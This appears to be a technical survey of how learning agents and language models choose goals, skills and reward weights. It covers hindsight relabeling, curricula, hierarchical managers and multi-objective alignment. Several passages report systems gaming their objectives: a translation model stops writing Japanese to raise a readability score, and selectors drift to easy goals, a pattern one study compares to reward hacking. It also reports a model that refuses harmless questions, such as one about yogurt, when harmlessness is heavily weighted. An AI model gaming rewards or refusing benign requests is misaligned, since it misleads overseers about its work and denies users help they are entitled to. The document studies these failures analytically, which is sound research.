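Training only on attempts that met their commanded goal has the opposite effect. The policies stay optimal, because no attempt at B counts toward A, but the selection update favors A, the easier goal. If the next goals come from the surviving records, A's share rises from 50% to 67%, then 80%, then 89%.

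### Choosing among several labels

When the program relabels an attempt with its final state, it has no choice to make. For richer tasks, such as reaching a place while saving energy and avoiding an obstacle, the same attempt earns some reward under many tasks, and the program has to pick one. Li and colleagues point out that picking the task under which the attempt earned the most reward is flawed, because if one task always gives 1 more than any other, the program will assign every attempt to that task.

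Eysenbach, Geng and colleagues (2020), in *Rewriting History with Inverse RL*, propose a better rule. Inverse reinforcement learning observes behavior and infers which reward function it was probably serving. Applied to the agent's own attempts, this gives the relabeling rule

q(ψ | τ) ∝ p(ψ) exp(R_ψ(τ) − log Z(ψ)),

where τ is the attempt, ψ a task, p(ψ) how common the task is, and R_ψ(τ) the attempt's total reward under it. Z(ψ) adds up exp(R_ψ) over all possible attempts, weighted by how readily the world allows each one. It is large when high rewards are easy to get, so an easy task needs a higher reward to claim an attempt.

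In a simple example, an easy task and a hard task are equally common, and only two attempts are possible, each weighted equally. The first attempt earns 5 on the easy task and 0 on the hard one. The second earns 4 on the easy task and 2 on the hard one. Z is then e⁵ + e⁴ ≈ 203 for the easy task and 1 + e² ≈ 8.4 for the hard one.

| Attempt | Easy reward | Hard reward | Chance of the easy label without Z | With Z |
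| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 5 | 0 | 99% | 86% |
| Second | 4 | 2 | 88% | 23% |

Including Z reduces the easy task's share of the labels from about 94% to 55%. The second attempt then usually gets the label of the hard task, on which it does better than the first. Adding a constant c to every reward of a task multiplies Z by eᶜ, so log Z also rises by c and the two changes cancel.

Summing over all possible attempts is usually impractical, so Eysenbach and colleagues estimate Z from a batch of recorded ones. Li and colleagues make a simpler comparison, assigning each attempt to the task on which it beats the largest share of earlier attempts. This method reached higher final performance than their baselines, in some cases with a fifth as much experience.

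The normalizing term does not correct the problem in the A/B example. In ordinary goal relabeling, a task's reward is 0 if the attempt ends at the goal and minus infinity otherwise, so each attempt has only one possible label and A still gets 75% of the labels. Eysenbach and colleagues prove that their relabeling never moves the data further from a target distribution, but this target is not the policy that succeeds most often. For goal A, the target gives a weight of 1 to reaching A by a and 1/2 to reaching A by b, which is the same 2-to-1 mixture that lowered success to 5/6.

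### Learning from the goal that was missed

After GCSL relabels an attempt, it discards the original goal. GCSL-NF, introduced in *Autonomous Learning from Success and Failure* (Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues, 2025), keeps that goal and uses each attempt twice to train a network that predicts whether an action will lead to a goal. The recorded action counts as a success for the relabeled goal. For the original goal, the training target is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how close the final state came to it. In the A/B example, this would supply the missing failures whenever the agent tried b for A and reached B.

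The closeness measure is also learned. A second network treats two states as close if the agent visited them within a few steps of each other, and as far apart if they came from different episodes or distant points in the same one. Because the network learns from the agent's own behavior, its measure of closeness depends somewhat on where the agent has been. But that measure is tied to the number of steps between visited states, which the agent can't change just by renaming its goal.

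In one test, Zhang and colleagues first trained each policy briefly to move right whatever its goal. GCSL never recovered, because it relabeled its rightward trips as successes for goals on the right, and imitating them strengthened the habit. GCSL-NF recovered almost fully. In another test, the goals moved without warning to the opposite room of a four-room map after 20,000 episodes. GCSL-NF returned to its earlier accuracy, while GCSL remained the weakest of the six methods.

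In a task with an obstacle, training on relabeled goals alone got stuck, and training on original goals alone improved slowly. When training used both, relabeled goals supplied most of the training signal early on, and original goals supplied more as the policy improved. On a simple robot-reaching task, however, GCSL learned fastest.

### Relabeling for language agents

When a language agent fails a task, the goal can be relabeled by writing new instructions. *Improving Language Agents through BREW* (Kirtania, Biyani and colleagues, 2025) uses this to build a library of written advice. A language model reads a failed run and writes a different task that the agent's behavior would have solved. The agent then attempts the new task from scratch. This turned about half of the failed runs into successful ones and raised the share of successes in the data from 50% to roughly 66%.

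Another model extracts lessons from all the runs. It writes a warning about what went wrong in a failed run, and a recipe to follow when the same behavior is paired with a task it does solve. The agent consults these notes on later tasks, and its weights do not change.

| Test | Score without notes | Score with BREW |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OSWorld (computer use), with the model o3 | 53.3 | 61.7 |
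| OSWorld, with GPT-5.2 | 63.0 | 68.3 |
| τ²-Bench (customer service with tools) | 56.6 | 62.5 |
| SpreadsheetBench | 44.3 | 48.5 |

These gains come from the whole system, which also searches over many versions of the notes. Kirtania and colleagues report that relabeling helped on all three benchmarks. In their discussion of search methods, they give a lower OSWorld score of 56.8 for the same search with o3. That run probably had no relabeling, and if so, relabeling accounts for 4.9 of the 8.4 points gained on OSWorld.

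Labels written as text are harder to choose because many descriptions fit the same run. "Edit the spreadsheet" might fit 90% of an agent's runs, and "sort the sales table by date" only 5%. A run that sorted the table by date satisfies both, so success alone gives no reason to prefer either. The inverse-reinforcement-learning rule favors the more specific one. If each description assigns a reward of 0 to runs that fit it and minus infinity to the rest, Z is proportional to the share of runs that fit, so the specific description is 18 times as likely to become the label.

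BREW leaves this choice to the language model that writes the new task, and that model could write vague descriptions. But half of the score for each version of the notes depends on how well the agent does on held-out tasks when using those notes. A recipe from a trivial relabeled task raises that half of the score only if it helps the agent with the held-out tasks.

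## Agents that set their own goals

Many agents choose a goal and then try to reach it, whereas hindsight relabeling assigns a goal after the attempt. Some of these agents also learn which goals to choose. One study tested the effect of this learning by running the same agent with a learned goal selector and with a fixed one.

### A learned selector against a fixed one

Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra (2016), in *Variational Intrinsic Control*, wanted an agent to discover what it can reliably do in an environment, without any task reward. Their agent has a set of numbered skills that mean nothing at first. At the start of an episode it draws a skill z, and the policy receives the number as an input. When the episode ends in state s, a second network, the discriminator, predicts from s which skill the agent was using. The agent's reward is

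r = log q(z | s) − log p(z),

where q(z | s) is the probability the discriminator gives to the right skill and p(z) is how often the selector picks that skill. With 30 equally likely skills, one that the discriminator always recognizes earns log 30, or about 3.4. One on which the discriminator can only guess earns 0.

Skills therefore earn reward by ending in different places. The average reward is a lower bound on the *mutual information* between skills and final states,

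I(Z; S) = H(Z) − H(Z | S).

The entropy H measures how spread out a distribution is. H(Z) is large when the agent uses many skills equally often, and H(Z | S) is small when the final state reveals the skill.

Gregor and colleagues' algorithm can also train the selector on this reward, so that it selects high-reward skills more often. *Diversity is All You Need* (Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues, 2018) keeps p(z) uniform instead. Its method, DIAYN, also applies the discriminator to every state of the episode and gives the policy a bonus for acting randomly.

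To see what the fixed selector contributed, Eysenbach and colleagues ran their method with a learned one. For a given discriminator, the best selector is

p(z) ∝ exp(ℓ(z)),

where ℓ(z) is the average of log q(z | s) over the states that skill z visits. This is the formula for the best selector under a KL penalty with β = 1 and a uniform reference. A penalty that strong might seem to allow only a mild tilt. But the discriminator keeps learning too, and it gives less probability to skills that the agent seldom uses.

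Suppose skill A always ends in one place, skill B always ends in another, and skill C is untrained and ends in each place half the time. At first the selector uses all three equally. When the agent ends up in A's place, an exact discriminator assigns a probability of 2/3 to A and 1/3 to C. The formula then reduces C's share of selections to 20%. After retraining, the discriminator assigns C a probability of only 20%, so the formula lowers C's share again.

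| Round | Share of skill C | Mutual information |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 33% | 0.46 |
| 1 | 20% | 0.55 |
| 2 | 11% | 0.62 |
| 3 | 6% | 0.65 |

The mutual information rises every round. When the skills never change, this update is the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, a standard way to compute how much information a channel can carry, and it leads to the best possible selector. Here the limit is log 2, or 0.69. If C had practiced enough to reach a third place, the mutual information could have been log 3, or 1.10, but the selector gives C less and less practice. Eysenbach and colleagues call this the Matthew effect, after the saying that the rich get richer.

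"Diversity Is All You Need" compares an agent that picks skills from a fixed uniform distribution p(z) with one that learns p(z). It measures the variety of skills each agent picks by their effective number, exp(H(Z)), which is 50 when the agent uses 50 skills equally. In tests on a simulated running robot, a balancing pendulum and a car that has to climb a hill, learning p(z) cut the effective number by about a factor of ten, to roughly five.

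The fixed, uniform selector also did better on imitation, which is closer to an outside measure. In 600 tasks, the system had to find the skill that best matched a recorded trajectory, and skills trained with the uniform selector matched more closely than those trained with a learned one. The recordings came from other runs of DIAYN, which may have favored the uniform selector.

This comparison tests a learned selector inside DIAYN, not the system that Gregor and colleagues ran. Achiam, Edwards and colleagues (2018) point out in *Variational Option Discovery Algorithms* that the original experiments with numbered skills kept the selector fixed, although the algorithm allowed it to learn. Later variants such as *IR-VIC* (2019) also fix it, citing DIAYN.

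A uniform selector doesn't guarantee useful skills, because the policy can still find easy ways to make its skills recognizable. Achiam and colleagues hide the agent's actions from the discriminator, because otherwise the agent could signal its skill through its actions and ignore the environment. Even so, their methods found no natural crawling or walking gait for a simulated toddler. The reward can also discourage exploration. Gregor and colleagues note that when an agent reaches an unfamiliar state, the discriminator probably predicts the wrong skill, so the agent gets less reward than it would in familiar states.

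Achiam and colleagues found that training with many skills from the start worked poorly. They instead started with a small number of skills, K, and raised it to about 1.5K + 1 whenever the discriminator gave the right skill a probability of about 86%, for example from 8 to 13 and then to 20. The objective therefore became harder each time the agent scored well on it. In their tests, this curriculum made learning faster and more stable for all three methods they compared, including DIAYN.

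### Practicing rare goals

A goal such as "the door is half open" has a meaning from the start, unlike a numbered skill, which gets its meaning from training. A user can also ask for that goal later. But the agent first has to find out which goals are possible. A robot that sees through a camera can't draw goals at random from the set of all images, because almost none of them show a real scene. The obvious alternative is to choose among states it has already visited.

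An agent that sets its own goals tends to keep practicing what it already does. In *Skew-Fit*, Pong, Dalal and colleagues (2019) gave an agent on a four-room map a nearly perfect policy. It could reach almost any goal it set, yet it mostly set goals near its starting point. In a simulated door-opening task, a similar system generated only goals that showed the door closed. A robot could get an excellent score on its own objective with such goals without touching the door.

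Skew-Fit gives rare states more weight when it trains the goal generator:

w(s) = q(s)^α, with α between −1 and 0.

Here q(s) is the probability density that the current generator assigns to state s. Suppose the door is closed in 90% of the visited states and open in 10%, and the generator reproduces those frequencies. With α = 0, open doors remain 10% of the goals. With α = −0.5 they rise to 25%, and with α = −1 to 50%.

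The objective is again mutual information, with goals in place of skills. The weights make the goals more varied, and ordinary goal-reaching training makes the result depend more closely on the goal. Pong and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the goals spread out until they cover all valid states uniformly, even if the set of valid states isn't known beforehand. One condition is that the states the agent reaches are at least as varied as its goals. Without it, the agent could stay in one place whatever its goal.

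They also compared α = −1 with α = 0, which switches the weighting off. They tested the agent on goals drawn evenly from all valid states, a distribution it had no access to during training. In a puck-pushing task, the weighting halved the final distance to the goal. On a real robot, the system without weighting only began to open a door after five hours, while the weighted system opened it to the requested angle about 95% of the time after five and a half hours.

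Skew-Fit's rule measures how rare a state is, not whether the agent can learn to reach it on purpose. If a gust of wind once blew the door into an odd position, the rule would give that position a large weight too.

### Goals of intermediate difficulty

A selector can look at success rates instead. Florensa, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Automatic Goal Generation for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, train on goals that satisfy

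0.1 ≤ success rate under the current policy ≤ 0.9.

When its success rate at a goal is below the lower limit, the agent almost never earns a reward and has little to learn from. Without the upper limit, it might keep practicing a few goals it has already mastered. The selector stops favoring a goal once the agent's success rate at it passes 90%, so a high score on the agent's own objective makes further practice on that goal less likely.

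Goal GAN estimates each goal's success rate from recent attempts and labels the goal by whether that rate falls within a target band. It then trains a generative adversarial network to produce goals within the band. In this kind of network, one part produces examples and another learns to tell good ones from bad. Two thirds of the next goals come from the generator, and the rest come from earlier rounds so that the agent doesn't forget what it has learned.

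In an ablation, Florensa and colleagues ignored the labels and trained the generator on every goal the agent had attempted. Random noise still made the goals spread outward, but a simulated four-legged robot learned more slowly, both in open space and in a U-shaped maze. The full system performed nearly as well as a version that needed much more sampling because it drew goals at random and kept only those inside the band, even though only about 20% of the full system's generated goals in the maze met that criterion. Any lower limit below 0.25 and any upper limit above 0.75 gave much the same result.

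In a separate maze with several paths, a simpler agent's average success over all reachable goals rose from 1.4% in the first round to 98% in round 100. The average includes goals the agent hadn't chosen, so the agent could not have raised it just by choosing easier goals.

The setter-solver method, which Sébastien Racanière and colleagues introduced in 2019, trains an agent on goals with a range of difficulties. A setter network proposes goals, a solver attempts them, and a judge predicts the solver's chance of success. The setter's training loss has three terms.

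| Term | What training does | What it prevents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Validity | Maximizes log p(g) for goals g that the solver has already reached | Meaningless or impossible goals |
| Feasibility | Minimizes (predicted log-odds of success − log-odds of f)² | Goals that are all easy or all hard |
| Coverage | Maximizes the entropy of the proposed goals | Proposing the same few goals repeatedly |

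The program draws f, the requested success rate, uniformly between 0 and 1. A setter that matches the requested rate perfectly proposes goals with a success rate above 90% only a tenth of the time. But the judge is a learned network, and if it underestimates the solver, the setter can propose easy goals that appear hard.

Success rates can also mislead when the outcome depends on luck. If an agent's goal is for a fair coin to land heads, it succeeds half the time however much it practices, so the goal never leaves Goal GAN's band. Florensa and colleagues rule this out by assuming that some policy can reliably reach any reachable goal. They consider this assumption reasonable for practical robotics.

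### Paying one agent to challenge another

Two other methods measure difficulty by time. In asymmetric self-play, which Sainbayar Sukhbaatar and colleagues introduced in 2017, an agent called Alice does something in the environment, and a second agent, Bob, has to repeat or undo it. If Alice takes t_A steps and Bob takes t_B, the rewards are

Alice: γ × max(0, t_B − t_A)
Bob: −γ × t_B

where γ is a scaling factor. Suppose Alice takes 5 steps. If Bob also takes 5, she earns nothing, and if he takes 12, she earns 7γ. A trivial task therefore doesn't pay. Alice also has to carry out the task herself, which rules out many impossible ones, and long tasks cost her time.

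The formula still rewards Alice for setting tasks that are too hard for Bob. When Bob fails, the program sets t_B to the time that was left in the episode after Alice's turn. If Alice takes 5 steps of an 80-step episode and Bob then fails, t_B is 75 and she receives 70γ, far more than she would for a task Bob solves slowly. Her reward is highest when she can do the task quickly and Bob can't do it at all, although it falls once Bob learns the task.

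When Florensa and colleagues adapted this method to their four-legged robot, the robot learned more slowly than it did with Goal GAN. The comparison counted only Bob's practice attempts, but Alice needed just as many, so the real difference was larger.

AMIGo, which Andres Campero and colleagues introduced in 2020, pays a teacher for goals that take a student at least t\* steps:

teacher's reward = +α if the student reaches the goal in t ≥ t\* steps
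teacher's reward = −β if the student reaches it sooner or never

The teacher therefore loses β for both trivial and impossible goals. The threshold t\* rises as the student improves, because with a fixed threshold of 5, the teacher could keep proposing goals that take 6 steps long after the student had mastered them. A student could also make an easy goal look hard by taking a detour, but later rewards count for less, so it has a reason to be quick.

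### Following progress

*Learning progress* deals with the coin toss directly. It measures how much the success rate has changed:

LP(g) = |recent success rate at g − earlier success rate at g|

The selector then picks goals in proportion to LP.

| Goal | Earlier success | Recent success | Inside the 0.1–0.9 band | Learning progress |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Already mastered | 98% | 98% | No | 0 |
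| Partly learned | 20% | 40% | Yes | 0.2 |
| Coin lands heads | 50% | 50% | Yes | 0 |
| Impossible | 0% | 0% | No | 0 |

Of these four goals, only the partly learned one has any learning progress. Because learning progress is an absolute value, a falling success rate also counts, so the agent returns to goals it is starting to forget.

This measure can be unreliable because the agent has to estimate it from a limited number of attempts. If it bases each rate on 20 tosses, the two estimates for the coin will differ by about 0.13 on average by chance, which is not far below the 0.2 for the goal on which it is making real progress. The agent also can't use the measure to distinguish an impossible goal from a hard one at which it hasn't yet succeeded. Some systems, such as CURIOUS (2018), therefore choose a fixed share of their goals at random.

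Florensa and colleagues also tested SAGG-RIAC, a method by Adrien Baranes and Pierre-Yves Oudeyer that divides the space of goals into regions and compares learning progress across them. It explored less efficiently than Goal GAN. As it kept subdividing the space, it increasingly chose goals from areas that already contained many regions. This seems to be a fault in how the method divides the space, not in learning progress as a measure.

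### Managers and workers

In a hierarchical agent, a manager policy sets subgoals and a worker policy tries to reach them. Whether the manager chooses easy subgoals depends mostly on how the designers reward it.

In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Hindsight*, Levy, Platt and Saenko (2018) give each level of the hierarchy a different reward. In the two-level version, the manager picks a state as a subgoal, and the worker has a limited number of steps to reach it. The worker receives a reward of 1 for reaching the subgoal and 0 otherwise. The manager receives the original task's reward.

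In one example, an agent starts on square 1 in a row of five squares and must reach square 5. Its worker can move up to two squares per subgoal. Suppose the worker reaches a subgoal two squares away 60% of the time and otherwise stays put, but always meets the subgoal "be on square 1".

| Manager's plan | Chance of meeting each subgoal | Value for the original task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stay on square 1 | 100% | 0 |
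| Go to square 3, then to square 5 | 60% | 0.79 |

The last column assumes a reward of 1 for arriving and a discount of 0.9 for each further subgoal. A manager rewarded for the worker's success would have it stay on square 1, but a manager given the task reward sends it to square 3. The trivial subgoal would be easier for the worker, but the manager chooses the subgoal.

Levy and colleagues also apply hindsight to the manager's decisions. If the manager chooses square 3 and the worker stops on square 2, the program records square 2 as the manager's choice. The manager can then learn how useful square 2 is before the worker is reliable. But like other relabeled attempts, these records contain no failures. In the version for continuous environments, the program therefore tests some subgoals without adding exploration noise and penalizes the manager when the worker misses one. This prevents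 the manager from settling on subgoals that are too hard. If the penalty were very large compared with the task reward, it could push the manager back toward overly easy subgoals.

On a row of nine squares, an agent with two levels of subgoals reached a success rate of nearly 100% after three episodes, while an agent without a hierarchy needed eight.

Director, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues introduced in 2022, divides the rewards in a similar way. Its manager picks a new goal every few steps and earns the task reward plus a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states. The worker earns reward only for getting close to the goal. The bonus matters when the task reward is rare, because until the agent first earns some, the task reward doesn't favor ambitious goals over trivial ones.

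Training the manager on the task reward also does not prevent the Matthew effect. Eysenbach and colleagues point out that when a manager and its skills learn together, the manager stops choosing skills that start out bad, so those skills get no chance to improve. DIAYN avoids this by choosing skills at random during training.

### Language models left free to choose

All the selectors so far follow rules that researchers designed. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) examines which goals language models choose when nobody gives them a rule. The models play a game with six potions, each with a secret recipe of two or four ingredients in a fixed order. On each trial the player picks a potion, picks the ingredients one by one, and learns whether the recipe was right.

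The game starts with 12 practice trials on assigned potions. The player then chooses potions freely for 144 trials, and finally takes a surprise test on all six potions and two new ones whose recipes can be worked out from the others. A random guess succeeds one time in 12 for a two-ingredient potion and one time in 24 for a four-ingredient potion. In the version of the game that Molinaro and colleagues print, four of the six potions need two ingredients and the other two need four. Trying every combination would take at most 96 attempts, so a methodical player has time to learn all six recipes.

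The human data come from 175 people who had played the game in an earlier study. They earned nothing extra for learning recipes and didn't know about the test. Each of five language models played 50 times in a text version, with the history of earlier trials in its prompt. Four were general-purpose models, and the fifth, Centaur, is a model that researchers fine-tuned on psychology experiments. The averages were:

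| Player | Two-ingredient potions chosen | Success during free choice | Success on the six potions at the test | Same potion as on the previous trial |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 61% | 40% | 64% | 54% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62% | 70% | 99% | 53% |
| GPT-5 | 93% | 87% | 22% | 93% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62% | 7% | 16% | 93% |
| Qwen3 32B | 88% | 68% | 19% | 94% |
| Centaur | 63% | 26% | 17% | 35% |

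GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B scored well above people while choosing their own goals but far below them on the test. The models typically found the recipe for one easy potion and brewed it repeatedly. Their median test score was 17%, the score a player gets for knowing one recipe out of six. People spread their choices much more widely. Their effective number of potions, calculated like DIAYN's effective number of skills, was about 5.3, compared with 1.1 for GPT-5.

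These results show both signs of easy-objective drift: a high score on the model's own objective and a poor result on an outside measure. But no training happened during the game, and the preference may have been there from the first free trial. Molinaro and colleagues compare the behavior to reward hacking. That seems too strong, because the prompt told the models to create potions and never told them to learn all the recipes. The people weren't told to either, yet most of them kept exploring.

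Molinaro and colleagues also list Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models biased toward easy goals. Its average share of two-ingredient potions was almost the same as people's, but its median was 100%, because most runs consisted almost entirely of one kind of potion. In every run, it chose the first potion on the list most often, so whether it chose an easy one depended mainly on the order of the list. It also rarely found the recipe, so it was not exploiting an easy success.

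Gemini 2.5 Pro was the exception. It learned nearly all the recipes, and it favored easy potions and repeated itself about as much as people did. Its choices were still somewhat less varied than theirs, and its scores differed less between runs than people's did between individuals.

GPT-5's reasoning effort was set to minimal, which might explain its narrow choices. Molinaro and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with three models that could write up to 100 words of reasoning before each answer.

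| Model, with reasoning | Two-ingredient potions chosen | Success during free choice | Success on the six potions at the test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58% | 79% | 100% |
| GPT-5 | 88% | 99% | 32% |
| Qwen3 32B | 85% | 85% | 38% |

Reasoning mostly helped GPT-5 with the potion it had already chosen. It repeated the previous potion on 98% of trials, more often than without reasoning. Qwen3 32B's choices became more varied, and its effective number of potions rose from 1.2 to about 2.1. Reasoning was limited to a hundred words, so the experiment doesn't show what either model would do with a large reasoning budget.

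Asking the models to act like university students in a psychology study made little difference. Replacing the potions with acrobatic moves raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's success rate during free choice from 7% to 45%, but the model still repeated its previous goal 96% of the time.

A second game separated persistence from a preference for easy goals. The player fills nets with one kind of sea animal at a time and loses any progress by switching to another. People tend to stick with a goal after it has stopped being the best one. GPT-5 stuck with its goals even longer and filled fewer nets, an average of 36.7 compared with 38.6 for people. Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched in only 10 of 40 runs, and only once in each, although the order of the options changed on every trial. Some of the narrowness in the potion game therefore probably comes from a general tendency to repeat earlier choices.

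The general-purpose models in the main experiment date from 2025, and their developers have since released several newer generations. Molinaro and colleagues separately tested GPT-5.4, the newest model in the study, at a medium reasoning setting on a rebuilt version of the website that people had used. It chose two-ingredient potions 93% of the time, as often as GPT-5, and scored 18% on the six potions at the test. But it succeeded on only 27% of its free trials, with a median of zero, because it often repeated the same potion and ingredients even when the recipe was wrong. Having to read the screen and click in the right places may have caused some of those failures.

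## Models that choose the weights on several rewards

In the potion game, each language model worked on one goal at a time. Many systems instead pursue several rewards at once, such as correctness and brevity, which training combines in a weighted sum. A system that controls the weights can avoid a hard objective without abandoning it, by giving it less weight.

### Telling a model what counts

A system can choose weights at run time only if its generator responds to them. SteerLM, which Yi Dong and colleagues introduced in 2023, conditions a language model on attribute levels. As *HelpSteer* (2023) describes the method, a separate model rates every response in the training data from 0 to 4 on attributes such as helpfulness. The generator then trains on the same responses with their ratings as an extra input, so a user can later request a level for each attribute. *HelpSteer2* (2024) points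 out that this training does not force new responses to match the requested levels. Its revised version of SteerLM samples several responses to each request and trains the model toward those that match the levels better.

Rewards-in-Context (2024) writes a target score for each reward into the prompt. As in hindsight relabeling, the training examples include the scores the responses actually received. At run time, the user supplies weights, and the designers' formula converts them into target scores. Conditional Language Policy (2024) conditions the model on the weights themselves and draws them at random during training.

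MAESTRO, the system in *Which Preferences to Train On?* (Lee, Cho and Park, 2026), states the weights in a line before the prompt, such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", and trains the model on a total reward with the same weights. When asked which animals one can hunt for fun, the trained model lists some if helpfulness has all the weight and refuses to answer if harmlessness does.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) observe in *Preference Orchestrator* that users often don't know which weights suit a question. They train a network, PRO, to predict the weights from the prompt. In one version, the generator receives these weights as extra tokens. In another, it receives only the prompt, and the weights affect only its reward during training.

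Before writing each stretch of text, Mancelle-3B (Castillo, Liu and colleagues, *Steerable by Design*, 2026) estimates which of 844 features of meaning the text will have. It then writes the text conditioned on those estimates, with the highest-ranked features marked as present and the lowest-ranked as absent. These features describe content and are not reward weights, but the same model both selects the features and writes the text.

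| System | Source of the conditions in training | Source at run time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SteerLM | Ratings of existing responses | The user |
| Rewards-in-Context | Reward scores of existing responses | The user, through a designer's formula |
| Conditional Language Policy | Random draws | The user |
| MAESTRO | A distribution that shifts toward poorly served weights | The user |
| PRO | A network | The same network, or the user |
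| Mancelle-3B | Features of the real text | The model itself, or a user who overrides it |

### The best weights lie at a corner

Suppose a network sets the weights, which sum to 1, and its own reward is the weighted score. If the current answers score 0.9 on style and 0.4 on correctness, equal weights give 0.65, while putting all the weight on style gives 0.9. As long as the scores are fixed, the network maximizes its reward by putting all the weight on the highest score, much as a network that chooses its own objective can do so by choosing an easy one.

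This conclusion still holds if the generator adapts to the weights. Suppose it always writes whichever of three kinds of answer scores best under the current weights: polished (0.9 on style, 0.4 on correctness), careful (0.5 and 0.8) or balanced (0.75 and 0.7).

| Weight on style | Best kind of answer | Weighted score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Careful | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | Balanced | 0.725 |
| 1 | Polished | 0.90 |

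For each kind of answer, the score changes linearly with the weight on style. The best available score at each weight is the highest of these lines, which together form a convex curve, so the maximum is still at an endpoint, where the weight on style is 0 or 1. A network that adjusts the weights in small steps might end at either endpoint. In this example, it moves toward correctness only if the weight on style starts below about 0.29, so it moves toward style if the weights start equal.

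Lee and colleagues observed the same dip in a trained model, whose weighted score was far higher when one reward had all the weight than when the weights were nearly even. Concentrating the weight on one reward can also serve the user badly. On one dataset, their model refused harmless questions, including one about the health benefits of yogurt, when harmlessness had most of the weight. The reward model used in training rewarded these refusals, while a different harmlessness model penalized them.

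MAESTRO's selector keeps a probability distribution over possible weights and shifts it toward those that give the current model the lowest weighted score, so training concentrates on difficult compromises. When the rewards were harmlessness and helpfulness, the model's lowest score across the weights was 0.76, compared with 0.41 for the best of four other methods. On a summarization task, where the two rewards barely conflicted, MAESTRO had no such advantage. Training took about 9 GPU hours, compared with 102 for training a separate model for each of eleven sets of weights.

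### When scale passes for ease

So far both rewards have run from 0 to 1. Suppose instead that style runs from 0 to 5 and averages 2, while correctness still runs from 0 to 1 and averages 0.8. The answers earn 40% of the possible style reward and 80% of the possible correctness reward, so style is the harder objective. A selector that maximizes the weighted total would still put all the weight on style, because 2 is more than 0.8. Even adding a constant to one reward could change the selector's choice.

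A constant has no effect on the generator's update, which subtracts the average over several attempts. What matters there is how much each reward varies between attempts. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, analyze GRPO, a common form of this update that also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the total rewards. If the rewards are uncorrelated, they prove that

correlation between reward i and the advantage = σᵢ / σ,

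where σᵢ is the standard deviation of reward i and σ that of the total. With standard deviations of 1 and 5, the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98. The generator learns almost entirely from the second reward, although both have the same nominal weight.

Ichihara and colleagues then trained models to translate English into Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. The readability reward varied more. One model learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped writing Japanese. An English sentence scored 0.99 for readability. Across the test set, the model's readability score rose from 0.67 to 0.90, and its accuracy score fell from 0.65 to 0.60. A judge model preferred its translations to those of the untrained model only 36% of the time.

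Their remedy, MO-GRPO, divides each reward by its own standard deviation before adding them. With this change, the judge preferred the trained model 69% of the time. The rewards' units no longer matter, but some rewards can still be easier to earn than others.

### Uncertainty weighting

Learning task weights from the same loss that they weight has a precedent in computer vision. Alex Kendall, Yarin Gal and Roberto Cipolla (2018) trained a single network to do several things with an image, such as estimating depth and labeling objects, and let training choose how much each task counted. For a task with loss L, they used

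L/(2σ²) + log σ,

where σ is a learned number that stands for the uncertainty in the task. The weight on the task is 1/(2σ²).

With the first term alone, training could drive the total to zero by making σ enormous, which amounts to ignoring every task. The log σ term makes that expensive. Setting the derivative with respect to σ to zero gives

−L/σ³ + 1/σ = 0, so σ² = L.

A task with a loss of 0.1 therefore gets a weight of 5, and a task with a loss of 1 gets a weight of 0.5. The penalty keeps the weights from falling to zero, but the easier task still gets ten times the weight of the harder one.

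The tilt toward the easy task is milder than these weights suggest. At the best σ, each task adds ½ + ½ log L to the total, so a 10% cut in either loss lowers the total by the same amount. Neglecting the hard task therefore brings no advantage if both losses can fall by the same proportion. But if only the easy task's loss can fall by a large proportion, training will favor that task. The formula also treats an easy task the same as one whose loss is measured in small units, because it depends only on the size of L.

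### Weights learned from comparisons

A network can learn weights without receiving the weighted score as its reward. ArmoRM, a reward model that Haoxiang Wang and colleagues introduced in 2024, rates responses on several attributes and combines the ratings with a *gating network*, which reads the prompt and outputs the weights. The gating network learns from human preferences, in the form of pairs of responses with a label for the better one. Its loss is

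−log sigmoid(weighted score of the better response − weighted score of the worse one).

Suppose both responses score 0.9 on style, while the better one scores 0.8 on correctness and the worse one 0.3. Putting all the weight on style makes the difference between their weighted scores zero, so the network gains nothing from the high style scores. It gains by putting weight on correctness, where the two responses differ.

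PRO also learns from preference data, but it uses only the better response in each pair. The network learns to predict

weight on reward k ∝ exp(score on reward k / τ),

where τ controls how strongly the weights favor the highest score. For the same pair, with τ = 0.1, the target puts 73% of the weight on style, although style did not separate the responses. Liu and colleagues reason that a preferred response reveals the right balance among rewards. High scores can show that a quality matters, but also that it is easy to achieve or that its reward model gives generous scores.

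Since the preference data is fixed, PRO cannot make its targets easier by changing the generator. Its weights also worked well in practice. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, a model trained with them won 63.5% of comparisons with a reference model, compared with 44.2% for equal weights on all four rewards and 55.3% for a single reward. Part of the gain over equal weights therefore comes from avoiding the damage they do. The paper's theorem about the advantage of adaptive weights is weaker support because, as printed, it gives only a lower bound on the remaining error, which cannot show that the error is small.

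### Following the gradient instead of the score

The weights can also change during training according to what the model still has to learn. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, trained models to solve math problems with rewards for accuracy, conciseness and clarity. They noticed that models learn conciseness quickly, after which further training on it achieves little. Their rule uses each reward's gradient gᵢ, the direction in which changing the model's parameters raises that reward fastest:

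Iᵢ = gᵢ · (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_K)

new wᵢ ∝ old wᵢ × exp(η Iᵢ / μ)

The dot product is large when a reward's gradient is large and points the same way as the others. The constants η and μ set the size of the step. If the gradients are (2, 0) for accuracy, (1, 0) for clarity and (0, 1) for conciseness, the values of I are 6, 3 and 1. With equal starting weights and η/μ = 0.1, one step raises the weight on accuracy to 43% and lowers the weight on conciseness to 26%.

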